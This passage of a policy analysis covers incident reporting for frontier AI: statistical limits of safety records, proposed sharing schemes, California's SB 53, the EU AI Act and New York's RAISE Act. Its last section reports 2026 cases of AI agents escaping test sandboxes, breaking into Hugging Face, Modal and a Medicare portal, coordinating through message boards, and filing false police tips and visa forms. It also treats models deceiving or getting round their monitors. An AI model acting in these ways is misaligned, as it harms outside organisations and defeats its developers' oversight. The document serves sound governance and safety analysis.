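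Each fact in a report that fits only half of a group halves the number of possible authors. It takes about 17 such facts to identify one pilot among 100,000 (2¹⁷ is about 131,000), but only two or three to identify one developer among five. The small railways had the same difficulty, but removing the details that identify a frontier developer may leave nothing in the report for others to learn from.

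*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. But if all the reports in a category came from one company, the category would still identify that company, so the number of companies in each category matters more than the number of reports. Suppose every answer on the form had to fit at least three of the five developers. Any yes-or-no question that distinguished between them would split them into two groups, one with fewer than three, so the form could not include it.

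Kolt and colleagues propose removing developers' names from the reports that rivals and outside experts receive, while letting the government know who sent each one. They accept that readers may still be able to infer the developer, for example from the kind of tests it ran. The proposal therefore protects a developer's reputation a little, but doesn't protect the developer from an authority that might punish it.

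### What a hundred safe releases would prove

Aviation has had enough crashes to learn from, but nobody can wait for a similar number of AI catastrophes. The fact that none has happened yet is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose developers have released 100 models without a catastrophe. Treat the releases as independent trials, each with the same chance *p* of causing one. The chance that all 100 go well is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3%:

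(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3% per release. After *n* safe releases the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so it would take about 30,000 safe releases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

A 3% limit is not very reassuring. If developers release 20 models a year, a 3% risk per model would mean a 46% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year (1 − 0.97²⁰). The actual risk may be far lower, but we cannot tell from the record whether it is 3% or one in a million per model.

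Counting conversations instead of releases makes the sample larger but doesn't solve the problem. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the rate at about three per billion, so the expected number of catastrophes in the next billion conversations could still be as high as three.

The calculation is also too generous to the developers. New models can do things that older ones could not, so early releases are poor evidence about later ones. Models may share flaws too. If the 100 releases belong to ten families, and the members of each family would all fail or succeed together, there are only ten independent trials and the limit rises to about 26%.

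Near-miss reports give developers and regulators more evidence than reports of harm alone. Suppose a developer's logs contain 1,000 attempts by an agent to get round a restriction. A later audit finds that an automatic monitor missed 50 of them, and that human reviewers missed two of those 50. About 0.2% of attempts therefore got past both safeguards, though none did harm. A regime that covered only harm would have produced no reports. The estimate is rough because it rests on two cases, but the near-miss reports would show which safeguard to improve and give other developers a reason to check theirs.

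The nuclear industry already reports weakened safeguards. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites an American plant that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility, which helps keep radiation from escaping after a meltdown, had stopped working for eight hours. The plant reported this even though there was no sign that a meltdown would occur.

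Near misses reveal only what models have tried so far. A more capable model might fool the monitor and the reviewers in the same way, so that both safeguards fail together. Developers can test whether a model could deceive its monitors if it tried, before this ability causes an incident. A regime meant to reduce catastrophic risk therefore needs the results of such tests as well as reports of near misses. According to Kolt and colleagues, the AI Incident Database collects neither.

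### Three kinds of information for three kinds of recipient

Kolt and colleagues designed their scheme around the two conditions that hold least well for frontier AI: that developers are willing to share information with rivals, and that the information is safe to share. They divide what developers know into three categories and limit who can see each.

| Category | What developers report | Who receives it |
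|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Existing models; current and planned training runs, including computing power, data and methods; what people use the models for | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or help with weapons | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
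| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards and monitoring; security, staff screening and customer screening, including cases where these failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

If a criminal used a model to write malicious software, other developers and the experts would learn how he misused it, but not how its developer built or trained it. The government would learn both, along with the developer's name. It could then ask whether other models now in training are likely to have the same ability.

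The experts, from universities and civil society, would also advise the government on what to ask for. They would need to know a field that officials do not know well enough, be good at finding weaknesses, and keep what they read secure.

The categories sometimes overlap, as with alignment methods, which fit both the first and the third. The design also shares information on the most dangerous subjects outside government. Results from tests of whether a model can help somebody obtain or make a pathogen count as information about risks, so by default they go to rivals and experts as well. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could send information about dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies, but other developers would then miss the warning.

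### Why would a developer join?

Under reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive it, as with the banks that pool data on their losses through ORX. This gives developers a reason to join and prevents others from benefiting without contributing.

Reciprocity has two weaknesses. The developer with the best safety team may have the most to contribute and the least to gain. A careless developer that stays out would not receive warnings that its customers and the public might need it to have. A strict rule would deliberately withhold the kind of warning that TWA's pilots never received in 1974, so the government would need to be free to alert everyone to an urgent danger.

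Kolt and colleagues expect other obstacles too, and suggest remedies for most of them.

| Obstacle | Proposed remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could learn trade secrets | Only the government sees how developers build their models | Some safety methods are also trade secrets |
| Reports could damage a developer's reputation | Remove its name before sharing with rivals and experts | Readers can often guess the name |
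| Reports could lead to lawsuits | A safe harbour, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation | It could protect careless developers |
| Developers fear that rivals will not take part | Joint commitments, backed by deposits that developers get back as they take part in good faith | Somebody has to judge good faith |
| Reports may be wrong or incomplete | Penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved independent auditors | Penalties can encourage defensive reporting |
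| Recipients may lack the capacity to protect or use reports | Government funding for staff and expertise | The money has to last as long as the regime |

The deposits and name removal belong to a voluntary version of the scheme, while the safe harbour, penalties and public funding need legislation. Apart from the safe harbour, neither version does much to stop a developer from testing less so that it has less to disclose. Kolt and colleagues also leave open whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger a report. A date is easier to enforce, but a capability threshold could require the report when the danger first appears, perhaps months before anyone plans a release.

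### Government learning first

Bommasani and colleagues put less weight on exchanges between developers. In the California report, they recommend adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, mainly so that governments can find out what harm AI does after release. If the law defines a reportable event by its outcome, such as an injury or a financial loss, officials do not have to predict every cause.

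They advise starting with a short, precise list of harms and extending it as reports come in. Gailmard and colleagues agree, and would at first require developers to report only severe incidents, leaving the rest to voluntary reports. They would also use existing channels where possible, so AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA and those in aircraft to ASRS. The officials who receive a report would then understand medicine or aviation, though perhaps not the AI model.

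A short list of reportable incidents keeps the number of reports manageable, and a regulator with few staff probably has to start with one. But it makes it harder to discover harms that nobody expected. People would have to report those voluntarily, and users often cannot tell what went wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would reward testing, which a duty to disclose can discourage on its own. But it would also remove the duty in cases where reports could reveal what the tests missed. Reducing some of the paperwork would be a safer reward than an exemption.

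The agreement between these proposals is weaker support than it appears, because Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho wrote the Stanford brief, co-wrote *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* with others, and contributed to the California report.

### Rapid response first

Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers only extreme threats to national security, such as attacks on power grids, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. His proposal draws more on the nuclear industry than on the pilots' scheme, and it has three stages.

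Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident is any event that weakens one of those claims. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and then discovers that the model is guiding such a person through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if the attack does not cause a power cut.

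The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of the discovery, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary. Afterwards the agency can examine the model and the developer's documents to find the cause. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

This definition avoids the problem that near misses have no agreed scale. Employees can compare an event with a claim the company has already made, instead of judging whether the event could plausibly have led to disaster. But a developer that claims less will have less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. However, it takes more judgement to decide whether an event has weakened a broader claim, and Ortega does not specify the standard of evidence.

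His regime also begins at public release, so it would not cover a dangerous event during a developer's own tests, although he says developers could write such cases for internal use too. It relies heavily on the agency's competence, because an agency with a day's notice and the power to give orders needs people who can understand a new kind of failure almost immediately.

### Borrowing aviation's protection from blame

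Other writers want to borrow aviation's rule that a safety report should not be used against the person who made it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory without being punitive, and suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

The case for some protection is strong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, warns that after a failure, firms and insurers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers, and bury the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. It therefore recommends making voluntary, anonymised reporting to a government database as easy as possible, with trend analysis and advice on good practice offered in return.

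But European just culture mainly protects individuals, while the AI Act places its reporting duty on companies. A first officer who enters the wrong altitude can show that he followed his training. It is much less clear what would count as an honest mistake by a company that chose its own tests, safeguards and release date. Protecting the company from all liability would also weaken its reason to take care and could leave victims without compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does not propose such complete protection, since it also favours disclosure mandates and clearer liability.

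A narrower protection would resemble the rules on American accident investigations more than the pilots' waiver. Courts could not use the developer's report to a safety body as evidence, but victims could still obtain the logs and sue. Engineers who reported honestly would keep their jobs, and the company would remain responsible for the harm.

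## Current reporting laws and voluntary schemes for frontier AI

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act are the main laws outside China that already require frontier AI developers to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nearly everything else is either a proposal that no legislature has passed or a voluntary commitment that a company could withdraw. California also already protects some engineers who report honestly, but it does not prevent a developer's incident reports from being used in court.

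### Four kinds of critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives the full text. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
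- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

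These thresholds leave out a lot. A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt. If an agent does $400 million of damage at each of three companies, the total is above $1 billion, but the developer could argue that these were three separate incidents, each below the threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) described the reportable incidents as including cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems, but the law's text covers only the most serious of these.

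Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so only it covers near misses. But the developer has to judge whether the model was deceptive and whether the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition doesn't cover a model that openly ignores an instruction or leaves its test environment without misleading anyone.

### What California learns, and whom it tells

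A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This reporting serves regulatory visibility. In the law's opening findings, the legislature called for prompt reports so that the government can monitor, assess and respond to new dangers.

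The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The law does not require the developer to explain the cause or say what it has changed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. European banks, by contrast, must follow their first notice with a report on the root cause.

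Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says its portal accepts their reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. This saves staff time, but it could mean that nobody reads a warning about an incident the developer has missed or hidden.

Little of this information is likely to reach other developers. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law has no procedure for warning a rival company that its model may have the same flaw. Unless an official decided to share it, a lesson could remain within one company, as United's warning did in 1974.

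The office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident that the office reviews the following week might not appear until January 2028. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and with so few developers, even an anonymised account may have to be vague. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that nothing met the thresholds, or that developers did not report incidents.

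### What developers must disclose when nothing has gone wrong

SB 53 puts further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

These disclosures serve the incentive goal better than the incident reports do, because outsiders can read them and compare what a company promised with what it did. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

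Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. The state could learn of a danger early from these summaries, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it.

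A developer that must summarise "any" assessment it makes may have a reason to make none. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But each developer writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds, so a company that suspects a danger outside its usual tests still has a reason not to look for it, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

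According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that the law would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of dealing with demonstrable harms. This fairly describes the frameworks and risk assessments, although preparing for a catastrophe means preparing for something that hasn't happened. It doesn't describe the duty to report incidents, which mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

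### Is a $1 million fine enough?

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty does not apply to them.

Even the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 also has no safe harbour. Suppose someone is injured after a developer loses control of a model, and the developer's investigation finds that it skipped a safeguard it had promised in its framework, which is a separate violation. If it reports the incident and reveals the skipped safeguard, it could pay $1 million. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it could pay $2 million, half of it for failing to report. With a 10% chance of detection, the average fine for staying silent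 would be $200,000. A developer that cared only about fines would stay silent if the chance of detection was below 50%.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the conscience of the people involved. The chance of detection also depends on who can see the incident. It could be well above 50% when a model injures a member of the public, because the victim or a journalist may expose the injury, but probably only employees will know if a model deceives its developer during internal work.

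SB 53 makes it easier for those employees to come forward. A large developer that departs from its own framework now breaks the law, which fills the gap that Bommasani and colleagues found in older whistleblower rules. If an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents has reasonable cause to believe this has happened, the developer may not punish her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. The law also protects her if she reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

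If she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Like the mining companies' financial reports, these internal reports inform people who control the budget about safety problems, but nobody outside the company sees them.

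The employment part of the law defines an incident more broadly, also including theft of model weights that leads to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees have these protections, but it does not expand what the developer must report.

### Two separate duties in the EU

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A high-risk system is a product for a sensitive use, such as choosing job applicants or controlling a medical device. General-purpose models are the underlying technology for many products.

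Suppose a software company uses a frontier developer's model to build a high-risk program for hospital emergency departments, and a patient dies after the program wrongly classes him as not urgent. The software company has to report the death under the rules for high-risk systems. The frontier developer may also have to report it under the rules for models. The two reports could go to different authorities, and someone would have to connect them to find out whether the model or the program was at fault.

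The rules for high-risk systems set fixed reporting deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days. In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. Schwab and colleagues explain that some providers will now report directly to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, rather than through member states, but the deadlines stay the same. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

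The rules for general-purpose models require developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but set no fixed number of days. An official who has heard nothing after two weeks therefore can't be sure that the developer is late. Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that there is no point at which a company can breach such a duty. That slightly overstates the problem, since a court could easily decide that six months was an undue delay.

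The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills this gap for companies that have signed it. They promise a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on what happened. They also promise updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This gives the AI Office both an early warning and a fuller account later, which SB 53 does not guarantee. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's reporting duty also binds developers that don't sign.

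| | California: SB 53 | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force | Law; main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Law, in force, with a voluntary code |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
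| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any appropriate authority | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | AI Office |
| Publication | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports |
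| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Administrative fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection | Exemption from public-records requests; whistleblower rules | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |

The EU gives developers a much stronger financial reason to report. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. But the combination of heavy fines and a vague duty also led American banks to file defensive reports. What counts as "serious harm", or as "indirectly" leading to a death, is largely a matter of judgement, so a cautious developer may report any tragedy in which someone had used its model. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the AI Office is less likely than FinCEN was to be overwhelmed with reports.

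Because the definitions differ, one event can be reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento, or the reverse.

| Event | California | EU duty for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a frontier model's weights but harm nobody | Not reportable | Reportable within five days under the code |
| An agent breaks into a company's network without deceiving its developer, and does $20 million of damage | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as serious harm to property |
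| A chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, and he does | Not reportable | Reportable if the model contributed to the death |
| A model hides what it is doing from its developer's monitors, which shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, but does no harm | Reportable | Probably not reportable as a serious incident |

Deception that causes no harm might still be reported to the AI Office by another route. The code defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues note that the developer itself assesses whether one matters. If it has reasonable grounds to think an event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, it must update its safety documents and send them to the office. This resembles Ortega's proposal to define an incident as anything that weakens a safety claim. The weakness, which Schwab and colleagues take from work by Gomez and colleagues, is that the developer both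 sees the problem and decides whether to report it.

### New York follows California's definition

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

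A shared definition means developers don't have to classify the same event under two sets of rules, and it would let the two states compare their figures. It also means New York's law has the same gaps as California's, despite its short deadline.

### What other countries require

Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found that ten had no duty of their own to report serious incidents, although two of those, France and Germany, rely on EU law. Outside the EU, none of the surveyed jurisdictions had a binding duty in force for AI model providers to report.

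Schwab and colleagues judge a reporting duty by whether it names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that imposed or recommended reporting, but 19 stated no consequence. Only three specified both a deadline and a consequence. Two were from the EU, and the other was a Brazilian rule that gives courts and other judicial bodies 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI.

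SB 53 has all four elements for large developers, while smaller frontier developers face no stated consequence. But the four-element test measures whether an authority can enforce a duty, which matters much more for accountability than for learning. NASA's scheme for pilots would fail the test because pilots face no penalty for not reporting to NASA.

India's 2025 AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database that people could report to without the threat of a penalty. An Indian committee on AI in finance also recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage firms to report early. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that treated the lack of a penalty as a design choice. This approach should work better for near misses than for deaths that a company would prefer to hide. Neither scheme is binding, and the database is still a proposal,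 so there is no evidence yet from India that the approach works.

South Korea has a binding AI law that covers developers of powerful models, but the law had no channel for reporting serious incidents when the survey was done. A draft rule that might add one was out for consultation. The only reporting provision came from the financial supervisor, whose voluntary guidance asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. This threshold is lower than the EU's or California's because a reasonable worry that an incident may occur is enough. The guidance does not apply to the developers of the models these companies use.

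Other countries also send AI incidents through channels for reporting other events, such as data breaches or cyberattacks. An existing regulator already knows the firms and has staff to read the reports, but the conditions that trigger a report may not cover an AI incident. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives thousands of customers bad advice for a month. If no personal data leaks, no service fails and nobody makes a suspicious payment, the bank may not have to report it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has adapted its trigger by telling firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes.

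None of the jurisdictions had a body responsible for combining reports from different companies. Schwab and colleagues point out that each company reports only on its own model or service, so nobody is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several models. NASA combines reports from different organizations in aviation, and ORX does so in banking.

### Sharing without a law

Voluntary schemes are one way to pool such knowledge. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI. The trigger for sharing is broader than California's trigger for reporting and doesn't depend on harm. A member that discovers a new way round its safeguards can warn the others before anyone uses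 it against them.

Forum members share the information with each other, so the arrangement serves awareness among the companies with the most capable models. It gives regulators no visibility and does not warn users or developers outside the Forum. It also puts little pressure on careless members, because the state cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary agreement and customers never see the information.

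An August 2026 proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange is modelled on NASA's scheme. An independent exchange could in principle accept reports from more people than the Forum does and share lessons with everyone who needs them. But NASA's scheme works partly because the FAA gives up some of its power to punish. A private exchange could remove a developer's name from a report, but it could not waive a fine under SB 53 or stop a victim from suing. It would need an agreement with the authorities that enforce the law, and probably legislation, to offer AI developers the protection that pilots have.

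In September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for publishing reports about misalignment in its own models, meaning behavior the developer did not intend. Publication has the widest reach of any of these arrangements, because rivals, researchers, officials and users can all read the same account. It is weaker as an incentive, because the company establishes the facts and decides what to publish, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer.

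### Federal plans and the state law

The United States has no general federal law that requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act is still a bill. A White House task force has demanded disclosures and plans a reporting process. A one-off demand can get officials information quickly, but only about things they know to ask about. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, issued guidance with partner agencies. Guidance can help companies agree on what to record and when to alert others, but it does not create a penalty for failing to report.

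Federal rules could still change what California requires. California law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The federal standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards, and violates California law if it doesn't.

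Federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against a large developer that chose to follow it. This would spare companies from filing the same report twice, which has been a problem for cyber incidents in the United States. But the federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop hearing directly about incidents at companies based there. SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced state rules with a statute that required reports in only a narrow set of cases, the public could end up with less reporting than before.

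### California's plan to widen the trigger

In September 2026, less than a year after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to it. The order came after AI agents had attacked outside companies. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how the state could require reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including such attacks.

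The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incident and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the deadline would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

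The wider trigger would matter more than the shorter deadline, because a deadline only applies to incidents that must be reported. Requiring reports of loss of control before it hurts someone would bring in more near misses. The legislature would still have to define loss of control. An agent that deletes the wrong file is outside its user's control in a trivial sense, and a law that covered every such error could overwhelm the office with reports.

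A developer may not know much after 48 hours. A short deadline suits an emergency, but SB 53 requires so little detail that the office might receive a hurried first account and never learn what went wrong. California could avoid this by also requiring a final report on causes and remedies, as the EU does for banks.

The recommendations would also give officials information that does not depend on a developer's willingness to report. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed independent organisations would assess large developers' models throughout development and give regulators their full findings. Existing whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Both changes would make hidden incidents more likely to be exposed, which would raise the expected penalty for hiding them even if the fine stayed the same.

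Auditors can be reluctant to give bad news to a company that pays them or controls their access. According to CalMatters, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The agencies therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself, and that it have the power to revoke the licences of auditors who are not independent enough.

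SB 53 does little to help developers learn from incidents, and the proposals would do slightly more. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. The guidance could carry those lessons to every developer, but shutdowns should be extremely rare, and most of what developers could learn from one another would come from incidents that didn't lead to one.

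None of this is law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the plan as recommendations, most of which the legislature would have to pass. On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He planned an executive order the following week to let agencies start administrative work before any bill passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work for "full incident reporting" but has not said which incidents that would include.

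## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of reporting

The attacks that led Newsom to ask for a wider reporting duty began in AI companies' own tests. In 2026 several developers discovered that agents they were training or evaluating had broken into other organisations' computers or sent real forms to public authorities, although nobody had told them to. California and the EU already had reporting laws, but the public heard about these events in other ways. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, traces the news to independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies their agents had breached.

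### Hugging Face finds an intruder

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its public models and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests.

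Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The victim therefore informed the developer, but reporting laws assume that the developer already knows.

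The rest came out gradually. On 29 July, Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published outside investigations. METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

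### An email to Services Australia

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the prime minister told the public later that month.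 OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July and the earliest of these tests to April.

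On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents. One of its models had been making up practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic, then found it in their records, marked as spam. Another model could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the real one on the State Department's website. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

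| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face told OpenAI | Hugging Face found the attack itself | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told EU authorities | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July and 26 August (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Services Australia, 10 September; prime minister's office, 19 September | Late September |
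| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police, 7 October; White House, 9 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 9 October | State Department, by 9 October; White House, 9 October | 9 October |

News of the false tip took 81 days to reach the police, and news of the Medicare breach took 83 days to reach Services Australia, but the delays had different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, based on the discovery date given by the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and nine more to tell the police. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach within 54 days, then waited another 29.

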